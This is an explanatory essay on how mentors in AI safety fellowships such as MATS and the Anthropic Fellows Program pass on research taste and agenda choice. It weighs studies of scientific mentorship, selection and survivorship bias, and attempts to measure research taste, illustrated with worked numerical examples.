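# How mentors pass on research taste and choice of agenda in AI safety

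## Mentored fellowships in AI safety and how mentorship is studied

AI safety is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Some researchers study the internal workings of models, a field called interpretability. Others test how models behave, design safeguards against models that work against their users, or study how governments and companies should govern AI.

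Many newcomers to AI safety research learn it in a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which an experienced researcher (the mentor) supervises a less experienced one (the fellow). Besides technique, the fellow may pick up the mentor's judgement about which problems deserve effort and the assumptions behind the mentor's agenda, meaning a set of connected research questions. There is little evidence from AI safety itself on how much fellows pick up in this way or whether the field benefits. Researchers who study science have examined mentorship in older fields for decades, mostly among doctoral students and postdocs, and much of what follows depends on how far their results apply to AI safety.

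In most sciences, the standard training for research is the PhD. AI safety relies on shorter programmes, partly because a PhD takes three to seven years depending on the country, which is long if very powerful AI could arrive soon. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* adds that employers in the field care more about good work than about degrees. Many mentors also work at non-profits or at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which do not award doctorates, and a fellowship lets them supervise newcomers for a few hours a week. In late 2025 MATS, which runs the largest of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors was holding organisations back. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, however, argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead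 research, while granting that most roles in the field call for some other preparation.

### What the fellowships consist of

MATS is an educational non-profit that works mainly from Berkeley and London. About 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 cohort received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's application data. That cohort had 100 mentors and was the largest MATS had run. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year. A 10-week cohort ended on 4 December 2026, a 12-week one begins on 19 January 2027, and the next summer cohort runs from 1 June to 20 August. MATS reported 631 alumni when it advertised the January cohort.

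Applicants to MATS choose among seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance, and then apply to streams within them. A stream consists of one mentor or group of mentors, their fellows and the agenda they share. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Over 12 weeks, that is at least 12 hours of mentor time in 480 hours of work. Many mentors give more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, two or three hours a week is fairly common. Most mentors also answer messages between meetings. MATS also employs research managers, who see most fellows weekly and help with plans and obstacles. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium.

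Streams differ in how fellows get their projects. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. A mentor in AI control, which is research on containing models that may not be trustworthy, proposes several projects by default but accepts pitches from fellows. In summer 2026 a large group of mentors pooled their streams into a "megastream". Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects at the start, and fellows had about a week to try some out. Whoever had pitched a project became its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn MATS cohort offered fellows wide latitude to choose projects within or close to a list of the mentor's own themes. A fellow's first topic therefore tends to be close to the mentor's agenda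 before the mentor has had time to influence the fellow.

After the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. About three quarters of all fellows continue into the extension, and MATS estimates that it makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. This is consistent with a simple calculation. If three quarters of a cohort stay for six months, the average fellow spends 4.5 months in the extension, compared with less than three in the main phase.

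The Anthropic Fellows Program is the best-known fellowship inside an AI company. It lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Mentors at Anthropic pitch project ideas that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The work is empirical, with a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and usually aims at a public output such as a paper. Applicants need no PhD, publications or earlier experience in machine learning. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), cleverhack's directory of such programmes, cites an estimate that about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants got in. Other programmes include LASR Labs in London (13 weeks), ERA in Cambridge (10 weeks), the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley (five months), GovAI's fellowships in AI governance, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg's *AI safety research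 landscape through the lens of fellowships* combines the public project lists of SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp with those of MATS.

All of these are much shorter than the training that most studies of mentorship examine. People who earned a science or engineering doctorate at a US institution in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years from the start of their doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. The median was the same in computer science. Zhou (2022) used a survey of 1,465 former postdocs in *How well did prior postdoctoral appointments prepare PhDs for their careers?*

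| Form of training | Length in months |
|---|---|
| MATS, main phase | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 |
| MATS, main phase and extension | about 8 to 15 |
| Postdoc in engineering, mathematics or computer science (average) | 27.0 |
| Postdoc in life and health sciences (average) | 37.3 |
| US PhD in science and engineering (median) | 67 |

A PhD lasts about 24 times as long as a 12-week fellowship. The gap is much smaller with the longest extension, which lets a fellow train for more than half as long as the average postdoc in computing. But postdocs already have a doctorate and have usually had a supervisor before, while many fellows are working with their first supervisor.

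### Genealogies, citations and topic distance

Researchers need a record of who trained whom to study mentorship across thousands of careers, and two websites provide one. The Mathematics Genealogy Project covers mathematics, statistics and computer science, but has no publication records. The Academic Family Tree began with neuroscience and now covers many other fields. Its registered users enter the names and the links between them. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations*, cleaned up its data and obtained 743,176 mentoring relationships among 738,989 researchers in 112 fields. They warn that a crowd-sourced site may not represent academics as a whole.

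The make-up of this dataset affects how well it applies to AI safety. About 85% of the relationships are between graduate students and their supervisors, 9% are postdoctoral, and 2.5% involve research assistants, whose position is perhaps the closest to a fellow's. Neuroscientists make up 16.7% of the researchers and computer scientists 2.8%.

A genealogy shows only that one person trained another. To find out what each went on to do, Ke and colleagues linked the tree to Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications. They first searched for papers that named both a mentor and their trainee, and identified 353,377 researchers. A second search, by name and institution, added 141,078. The two searches still missed more than a third of the people in the tree, and coverage varied by field, from 82% of computer scientists to only 26% of researchers in literature. Trainees who left before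 publishing with their mentor are more likely to be missing, because the first search depends on joint papers.

Studies usually measure a researcher's impact by counting how often later papers cite their work. Citations accumulate over time, and faster in some fields than in others, so a fair comparison either uses people from the same field and career stage or counts only the citations a paper gains within a fixed number of years. Even then, citations measure attention, which a famous co-author can attract regardless of the work's quality. They suit AI safety less well than most fields because some of the research appears on blogs and forums that citation databases cover poorly. Some studies use other outcomes, such as whether a trainee gets an academic post or how many trainees they later train.

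The common way to measure how closely a trainee follows the mentor's subject is to turn each paper into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, then average the vectors of each person's papers and compute the distance between the two averages. One way to build the vectors, TF-IDF, gives each paper a number for every word in the whole collection. The number is high when the word is frequent in that paper and rare in others, so "hippocampus" counts for much more than "result". The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. It is 0 when two people use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they have no words in common.

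With a vocabulary of two words, a mentor's work might score 4 on the first and 3 on the second. A trainee whose work scores 3 and 4 has a cosine of (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96 with the mentor, and so a distance of 0.04. Another trainee, whose work scores 0 and 5, has a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4.

Word counts can miss the similarity between two papers that discuss the same subject in different terms. Ke and colleagues therefore also used SPECTER, a neural network trained on citation links to give papers on related subjects similar vectors even if their wording differs. To check both methods, they compared each PhD trainee's distance from the mentor with the distance from a randomly chosen researcher. The mentor was closer for 97.4% of trainees by TF-IDF and for 98.4% by SPECTER. This test is easy to pass because a random researcher usually works in another discipline. The results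 are good evidence that the vectors can distinguish neuroscience from economics, but much weaker evidence that they can distinguish two agendas within AI safety.

Other measures use citations instead of text. They count two researchers as close if their papers cite the same earlier work, or if their papers fall into the same cluster of articles that cite one another. Papers that a mentor and trainee write together distort both text and citation measures, because they enter both people's averages and draw them closer, whatever the trainee would have chosen alone. To study the trainee's own direction, researchers have to look at papers without the mentor's name or papers from after the training ended.

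### Selection and survivorship bias

If data of this kind show that papers by prominent mentors' trainees are cited more than other trainees' papers, the mentors may have taught their trainees something. But prominent mentors can also choose the strongest applicants. Selection, the matching of able or like-minded trainees with certain mentors, can look exactly like the mentors' influence.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose 40% of able trainees and 10% of other trainees write a highly cited paper, regardless of who mentors them. A group of prominent mentors takes on 80 able trainees and 20 others, while a group of ordinary mentors takes on 20 able trainees and 80 others. In the prominent group, 34 of the 100 trainees will write a highly cited paper, compared with 16 of 100 in the ordinary group. This gap of 18 percentage points is due entirely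 to which trainees each group took on.

Researchers have two standard tools against this, matching and regression. Matching pairs each trainee of a prominent mentor with a trainee of an ordinary mentor who looks the same on paper (same field, same year, similar university, similar early record) and compares how the two fare. Regression fits an equation that predicts the outcome from the mentor's standing and the trainee's recorded traits. The coefficient on the mentor's standing estimates how much the outcome differs with that standing among trainees who are otherwise alike. Matching drops trainees who have no counterpart, while regression keeps them but relies on the equation having the right form. In the example, either tool would remove the whole gap if the data recorded which trainees were able.

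The data never quite record everything that matters. Suppose they show only whether a trainee had won a prize before starting, and that 75% of able trainees had won one, compared with 25% of the others. Among the prize-winners, 38% of those with prominent mentors succeed, against 23% of those with ordinary mentors. Among trainees without a prize, the figures are 27% and 12%. Matching on prizes has therefore reduced the false effect only from 18 points to about 15. Databases seldom record drive, curiosity and good judgement at entry, so neither tool can fully adjust for them.

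A study can also control for too much. Matching trainees on their first papers, for example, removes part of the influence the study is meant to measure if the mentor helped write those papers. The best evidence comes from rare events that pair or separate mentors and trainees for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a lottery or a mentor's sudden death.

MATS fellows apply to streams whose research already appeals to them, so selection reflects their interests as well as their ability. A fellow who later publishes on the mentor's topic might well have done so without the fellowship.

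Survivorship bias is a separate error that arises when a study includes only people who stayed in research. In a hypothetical cohort, 100 trainees abandon their mentor's topic and 100 keep it. Thirty of those who change topic remain in research, and 15 of them become highly cited. Eighty of those who keep the topic remain, and 20 of them become highly cited. A database of active researchers would show a success rate of 50% for those who changed topic and 25% for those who kept it, and a reader might conclude that trainees should change topic. But the success rates among all the trainees who started are 15% and 20%, which would support the opposite advice.

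Matching and regression can't correct for people missing from the data, since they only compare the people in it. The solution is to start from a list of everyone who entered training and trace them all, including those who left. Genealogies that volunteers compile from memory rarely provide such a list. Fellowships do have an application record for every entrant, but their follow-up is weak. *MATS fellow selection* cautions that the programme's alumni survey is optional, that engaged and successful alumni are over-represented in it, and that its results are best read as an upper bound.

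## What research taste is and how it is learned from another person

People in AI safety usually use "research taste" to mean the judgement a researcher uses to decide what to work on. Genealogies and publication records show who trained a researcher and what the researcher later published, but not how the researcher makes that decision.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish interpretability as a field, defines taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who mentors MATS fellows, uses the term more broadly, for the judgement behind every research decision that has no obvious right answer. These include whether to pursue an odd result, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and which finding to put at the centre of a paper. Nanda also counts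 explicit reasoning as part of taste, whereas *Research Taste*, a short entry on LessWrong, a forum that carries much AI safety writing, describes taste as an intuition.

A workable definition of research taste for fellowships is the judgement that guides open research decisions, above all which problems and experiments are worth the time. This is broader than Olah's definition, which leaves out most of what a fellow decides, since many mentors propose the project themselves but the fellow still has to choose experiments every week. It is narrower than Nanda's, which also covers how to write a paper. *TastyBench* (2025), an attempt to measure taste in AI models, divides it into strategic taste, used to choose a problem, and tactical taste, used to decide how to tackle it.

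### Skill, agendas and agreement

Technical skill is the ability to carry out a decision well. A fellow who writes flawless code for an experiment that could not change anyone's mind has skill but lacks taste. Failed projects are harder to classify, because a bug in the code can make a good idea produce the same disappointing graph as a bad one. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two AI models separately implement the same 66 ideas for changing machine learning programs. The two versions gave nearly the same result in 58 cases, and the exceptions included ideas that left choices open and runs that broke down. The result of a small, precise idea is therefore good evidence about the idea itself. Fellowship projects are rarely so precise, and a failure often leaves it unclear whether the fellow lacked taste or skill.

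Taste also differs from holding an agenda. Olah advises students whose interests differ from their supervisor's to move elsewhere or to adopt the group's interests for a while and exercise good taste within them. The second option makes sense only if someone can choose well within an agenda without being committed to it. Taste is harder to judge when a researcher spends three years picking the most informative experiments within an agenda whose central assumption turns out to be false. The researcher's tactical taste was good, but whether their strategic taste was bad depends on how much evidence against the assumption was available at the time.

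People can easily mistake agreement with a mentor for research taste. A fellow who can predict the mentor's verdict on any idea may have learned the mentor's reasons or only the mentor's preferences. The difference shows only when the mentor is wrong or when the fellow moves to a problem on which the mentor has no view.

### Why taste is slow to learn alone

A researcher who works alone has to learn from outcomes, and finds out whether a problem was worth the effort only months after choosing it, once the setup and experiments are done. Olah estimates that this yields only a few pieces of feedback a year. The feedback is also noisy, because good choices can fail through bad luck and poor ones can succeed through hard work. The researcher also never learns how the problems they didn't choose would have turned out.

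Chance makes it hard to tell from a few projects which way of choosing problems works better. Suppose a researcher tries two ways, such as extending recent papers and following up odd results, and one leads to a successful project 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. After five projects of each kind, the better method has only a 63% chance of having produced more successes. The chance of a tie is 20%, and the chance that the worse method looks better is 17%. At four months a project, the ten projects would take more than three years.

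Tactical decisions bring quicker feedback, since a researcher can often see within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed and try another. Nanda therefore expects newcomers to get better at designing and interpreting experiments long before they can choose problems well, and thinks it normal for them to rely on others for their first problems.

### What a mentor adds

A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback by judging ideas before anyone tests them. Testing ten ideas one after another at four months each would take 40 months, while a mentor can comment on all ten in an hour. The mentor's judgments are less reliable than test results, but they come so much faster that a trainee may still learn more from them.

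Most of Olah's five exercises are ways to get substitute feedback of this kind. In the first, the trainee lists research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ones they still disagree about after reflection. In the second, the trainee notices when other people try an idea the trainee once had, and compares their results with what the trainee expected. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. In the last exercise, trainees ask where their own taste and their community's taste have gone wrong in recent years, and make the strongest case for a neighbouring school of research with different taste. Only the second exercise regularly shows trainees how their own ideas turned out. The ratings and interviews give them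 opinions, which the last exercise helps them check.

Nanda compares learning taste with training a neural network, which starts out giving poor answers and improves as it sees more examples. A mentor's answers resemble the labels in supervised learning, which give the network the right answer for each example. Research on one's own resembles reinforcement learning in which the network must act and then wait for a reward that rarely comes. Nanda suggests that trainees predict the mentor's answer and reasoning before they ask, examine every surprise, then repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they have missed. Trainees can also learn the mentor's mistakes this way, just as a network trained on labels learns the labeller's mistakes.

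Labels cover only what a mentor can put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully state. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he argues that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master absorbs the rules of the craft without noticing, even rules the master follows but could not state. Written advice can't replace this. In another passage, quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), Polanyi describes the stated rules of an art as maxims that guide only people who can combine them with practical knowledge. A fellow who watches a mentor read a surprising graph may learn when to distrust a result, even if neither could write down the rule.

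Polanyi accepted that such learning depends on authority. Apprentices have to trust the master's way of working before they can explain why it works, and to that extent they imitate it uncritically. If the master has a bad habit, they have no obvious way to avoid copying it.

Mentors also pass on standards for how good a piece of work has to be and how important a problem should be to justify a year's work. The best-known evidence comes from *Scientific Elite* (1977), for which the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. Laureates who had trained under eminent scientists recalled learning standards and a way of thinking from them, and gave less weight to factual knowledge. But these are successful people's memories from many years later, and equally ambitious apprentices who never won a prize might have described their training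 under the same scientists in the same way. Zuckerman also found that future laureates gained advantages at each stage of their careers, so a place with an eminent scientist may partly have reflected the promise they had already shown.

Some researchers think that trainees should listen less to their mentors. Olah published several replies to the exercises. In one, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy blamed most of his research errors on listening to the criticisms of respected mentors, and said that everybody had at first dismissed most of his best ideas. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers, who have agendas of their own. Olah saw much truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

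### Agreement and accuracy in a worked example

How far a trainee should defer depends on how often the mentor is right when the two disagree. Suppose a fellow and a mentor each rank ten project ideas, with 1 as the best. After they have worked together for several months, the fellow ranks the ideas again without looking at the mentor's list. Other teams carry out all ten projects, and a year later the results show which ideas were best.

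| Idea | Mentor's rank | Fellow's rank at the start | Fellow's rank after some months | Rank by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| G | 7 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| H | 8 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| I | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| J | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

A simple way to compare two rankings of ten ideas is to count how many of the 45 possible pairs they put in the same order. Random guessing would match half of them on average. At the start, the fellow agrees with the mentor on 23 pairs (51%) and with the results on 26 (58%), while the mentor agrees with the results on 30 (67%). Some months later, the fellow agrees with the mentor on 43 pairs (96%), an increase of 20, but with the results on only 30 (67%), an increase of four.

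At the start, the fellow and the mentor disagreed on 22 pairs. The mentor was right about 13 of these and the fellow about nine. A fellow who adopts the mentor's view of all 22 corrects 13 mistakes and makes nine new ones, which accounts for the improvement of four. (The two pairs on which they still differ at the end cancel out.) Eight of the nine new mistakes involve idea J, which the fellow had ranked second and the mentor last, and which turned out to be the best.

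Copying the mentor therefore makes a fellow more accurate only if the mentor is right in more than half of their disagreements, and a fellow who copies exactly can only be as accurate as the mentor. The same training would have made the fellow's judgement worse if it had started out better than the mentor's. A fellow who weighs each of the mentor's arguments might keep the 13 gains and some of the nine pairs, but would need a way to tell good arguments from bad ones.

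In a real fellowship, the mentor and fellow would probably never discover the error about idea J. The fellow has time for only one or two projects and is likely to pick them from the top of the mentor's list. The two therefore learn little about how accurate their judgments are, though they can see at every meeting how well they agree.

### What attempts to measure taste have found

MATS tried to test applicants' research taste when it selected fellows for summer 2026. Streams in its empirical track could ask applicants to complete an exercise assessing a hypothetical research direction, and 393 applicants took it. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares applicants' scores on the exercise with whether they appeared on at least one stream's list.

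The analysis reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Streams ranked 103 of the 393 applicants, and the ranked applicant had the higher score in about 63% of the possible pairs (95% confidence interval for the AUC, 0.57 to 0.69). Streams ranked 47% of the applicants graded as exceeding expectations on the test and 12% of those graded as below expectations.

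The AUC here measures how well the test predicts mentors' decisions, so it is not evidence that high scorers pick better projects. It may also overstate how well the test predicts those decisions. Streams ranked only 12% of the applicants flagged for misusing AI, despite their high scores, and MATS concludes that the streams discounted those scores. This suggests that mentors could see the test results. If so, scores and rankings may be linked partly because mentors used the test to rank applicants.

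The scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the general score that MATS used to screen applicants, which combined research skills, technical ability and soft skills. This fits the view that taste and skill are different. Mentors' preferences also varied by stream. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability gave a lot of weight to mathematics, while those in control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills.

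If experienced researchers shared a single standard, it would matter less which of them a fellow learned from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives some idea of how much they agree. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues then compared pairs of proposals on the same question and measured how often researchers who had not spoken to each other preferred the same one.

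The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly more than chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only when researchers were strongly confident after discussion, reaching 68% in 65 comparisons. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion, and some of the disagreement was due to haste. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the text. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. More time to read would not necessarily settle these. The taste a fellow picks up on such questions probably depends a good deal on the mentor.

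Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from these judgements, keeping only 92 pairs on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference. Other researchers matched those preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but in the terms of the ten-idea example they measure agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals.

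Other measures of research taste also don't test how accurately someone predicts results. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026) hid the follow-up experiments in four AI safety papers and had AI models propose their own. Together, the models recovered all eight of the hidden findings in one paper but only two of seven in another. A good experiment that the original researchers had not thought of would count as a miss. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on citation data to recognise ideas with potential for long-term impact. This rewards a model for predicting what other researchers will cite, not for agreeing with a mentor or predicting results accurately.

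A few studies compare predictions with results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts in language processing pairs of published methods and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 difficult pairs, and 68% of the participants had published on the topic they judged. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as random guessing. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to about 63%.

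Individual experts matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more often than chance would produce. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that the task is hard than that experts share a mistaken taste. However, it points to one common error, since experts often picked the more mathematically complex of two methods when it was the worse one.

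Early verdicts can also be wrong about a whole class of ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), each project took around 100 hours, and before the work began reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas had lost their lead. A mentor who rates a list of ideas in an hour is in much the same position as the reviewers who scored these ideas before the work began.

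Training on enough past results can improve predictions. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons, which raised its accuracy on newer ones from about 52% to 77%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on more than 10,000 pairs and also reached 77%, against 61% for GPT-5, which had no such training. These findings support Nanda's view of taste as something learned from many examples, but no researcher lives through thousands of project outcomes. The predictions were also about which method scores higher on a benchmark. Judging whether the benchmark measures anything important takes strategic taste, which a fellow would still have to learn from slower and less certain evidence.

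Bansal and colleagues asked five AI models to predict both the direction and the size of the effect that each of 269 changes would have on the scores of machine learning programs on eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual effects, or an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.49. Bansal and colleagues point out that if predictions and effects follow a normal distribution, the correlation equals the share of the possible gain that someone will get on average by picking the idea they rate highest. The possible gain is how much better the best idea is than a random pick. By the same formula, a mentor whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 with results would still get 30% of the possible gain, so taste can be worth having even when it is often wrong.

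GPT-6 Astra's predictions were accurate on one task (R² of 0.81) and nearly useless on another (R² of 0.02), although both were ordinary machine learning problems. If human judgement is even roughly as uneven, a mentor's good record on one kind of problem is weak evidence about their judgement of another kind.

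## Whether good mentors make successful researchers or attract them

If mentors pass on good judgement, their trainees should do better research long after the training ends. The trainees of eminent scientists do tend to succeed. Nobel laureates, for example, have significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and trainees, according to a network analysis that *Mentorship, memory, and honor* cites under the heading "Scientific proof that mentorship has an influence on the career". But the pattern is proof of influence only if several other things are true. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

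1. Trainees of eminent mentors succeed more often than other trainees.
2. They were no more able or ambitious than the others when they started.
3. They succeed because of their research, and not because of their mentor's name and contacts.
4. Their research is better because of what the mentor taught them, and not because of the laboratory's money or its other staff.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is false if the main rival explanation, selection, is correct. The last two matter especially for research taste, because a trainee who gains only a reference from a famous mentor has not learned to choose better problems.

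### Future prizewinners and mentors with equal records

The best-known attempt to separate influence from selection is *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020). The study covers 37,157 mentors and trainees who published 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. The links between mentors and trainees came mainly from ProQuest's database of PhD theses, which officially records supervisors, and were supplemented with two genealogies compiled by volunteers.

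Assigning students to mentors by lottery would settle the question but could harm the students' careers. Ma and colleagues instead matched scientists who later won a prize with scientists who did not, so that a prospective student could not have told them apart. They matched on 11 attributes: discipline, gender, year of first publication, university rank, topic expertise, number of papers, citations, h-index (a measure that combines papers and citations), the standing of the journals they published in, number of students and number of co-authors. Attributes that change over a career, such as citations, had to match year by year until the first prize.

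The comparison included trainees of future prizewinners only if they had graduated before the prize was awarded. These trainees could not have chosen their mentors because of the prize, so mentors who later won and mentors who did not should have attracted equally promising people. On this reasoning, the two groups of mentors differed only in a hidden ability to produce and communicate prizewinning research, which the prize later revealed.

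Trainees of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as trainees of the matched mentors. The ratio fell to 2.1 when Ma and colleagues ran a regression that compared trainees within matched groups and adjusted for further differences. They also looked at whether trainees were elected to the US National Academy of Sciences or became "superstars", meaning prizewinners who belonged to the Academy and ranked in the top 25% of their field for citations. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

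| Trainee's outcome | Raw ratio | Ratio in matched regression | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joins the National Academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The result for prizes is fairly robust, but the confidence intervals for the other two results only just exclude no difference. Those two are also not independent of the first. Ma and colleagues estimate that the trainee's own prizes account for 74% of the link between having a future prizewinner as mentor and joining the Academy.

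Part of the fall from 5.2 to 2.1 may reflect mentoring rather than selection, because the regression also adjusts for three things a good mentor could improve: the trainee's citations, number of co-authors and whether they had written a paper with a prizewinner.

### Whether equal records attract equal trainees

The design assumes that mentors with equal visible records attract equally able trainees. Ma and colleagues tested this in several ways. Trainees of future prizewinners and of other mentors found first jobs at similar universities. Across three ranks of institution, the shares were 5.1%, 64.5% and 30.4% for future prizewinners' trainees and 5.3%, 64.8% and 29.9% for the others. The two groups also went on to supervise similar numbers of students. A sample with IQ data from Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, showed no significant difference either.

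These checks are weaker than they look. Three broad ranks of university can hide large differences in promise, and IQ scores from such a society may cover too narrow a range to reveal them. Equal first jobs are only indirect evidence of how the trainees compared at the start, because the first job comes after the training. If future prizewinners were better teachers, their students might have started out weaker and caught up by graduation, or the benefit might not yet have been visible to employers.

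A more basic problem is that people in the field can easily see abilities that a citation database doesn't record. Students hear lectures, read papers and ask their teachers whom to work with. A perceptive student might recognise an exceptional mentor years before a prize committee does, and a mentor who is good at picking problems may also be good at picking students. If so, the trainees of future prizewinners would have had better judgement from the start, and the 11 attributes would not capture it.

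The most puzzling evidence is that the trainees of future prizewinners did worse for about ten years after graduation. They averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the other group, and had fewer papers and co-authors. They then pulled ahead on citations, papers and h-index. Because an early lead in science normally grows, Ma and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative given this slow start.

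That is a fair argument against the simplest kind of selection, in which future prizewinners got the students who were quickest to publish. It works less well against selection on temperament, because someone who prefers slow, ambitious problems will tend to have a weak record at first and a strong one later. The future prizewinners may have taught their trainees to work this way or attracted people who already did.

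### Whether prizes favour insiders

Even if the trainees started out equal, their prizes might partly reflect their mentors' standing. A mentor who has won a major prize is a powerful nominator whose name committees recognise. Ma and colleagues addressed this by restricting the sample to trainees who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize and so had time to build their own reputations. The ratios barely changed, at 5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for the Academy. But scientists often win their main prizes well into their careers, so many of these trainees would still have been competing for prizes after their mentor had won one.

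This possibility is worth taking seriously. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* reports that prizes have grown in number but become more concentrated within a small network of elite scientists and their trainees. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* likewise describes a small elite that wins more than one prize. *Scientific prizes* also quotes a 1994 statement by the International Congress of Mathematicians that past Fields Medal winners were "only a selection from a much larger group" of mathematicians whose impact was at least as great. If prizes go partly by luck to one of several equals, the winner may have had no hidden ability to pass on, and the trainees' advantage would have to come from somewhere else, such as the prize itself.

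The Academy results fit this explanation too. Existing members elect new ones, and a trainee whose mentor belonged to the Academy had about 2.1 times the odds of joining it, after adjustment, compared with 1.4 times for a trainee of a future prizewinner. However, membership is also a sign of good science, so the higher odds could come from either the mentor's vote or good teaching.

The trainees of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize, but only 1.8 times as likely to have a high citation impact. That gap is about what one would expect without any favouritism, although favouritism could also produce it, since a small committee awards a prize while thousands of researchers decide whom to cite. Prizes are much rarer than good citation records, and a small difference between two groups looks larger at the extremes. If one group's ability followed a normal distribution and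 the other's was the same but half a standard deviation higher, the second group would have 1.7 times as many people above the first group's top 25% mark and 4.8 times as many above its top 0.1% mark.

### Trainees who leave the mentor's topics

Ma and colleagues also found that trainees succeeded more often if they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. After adjustment, a rise of 0.1 in the measure of topic dissimilarity was associated with about 20% higher odds of a prize and 35% higher odds of joining the Academy. Trainees who wrote every paper with their mentor had 78% lower odds of a prize than those who wrote none with their mentor, according to the paper's text, or 94% lower odds according to its regression table.

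Mentors seem to see success differently. Ma and colleagues cite an older survey of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly named people with careers "essentially identical to their own" as their most successful trainees.

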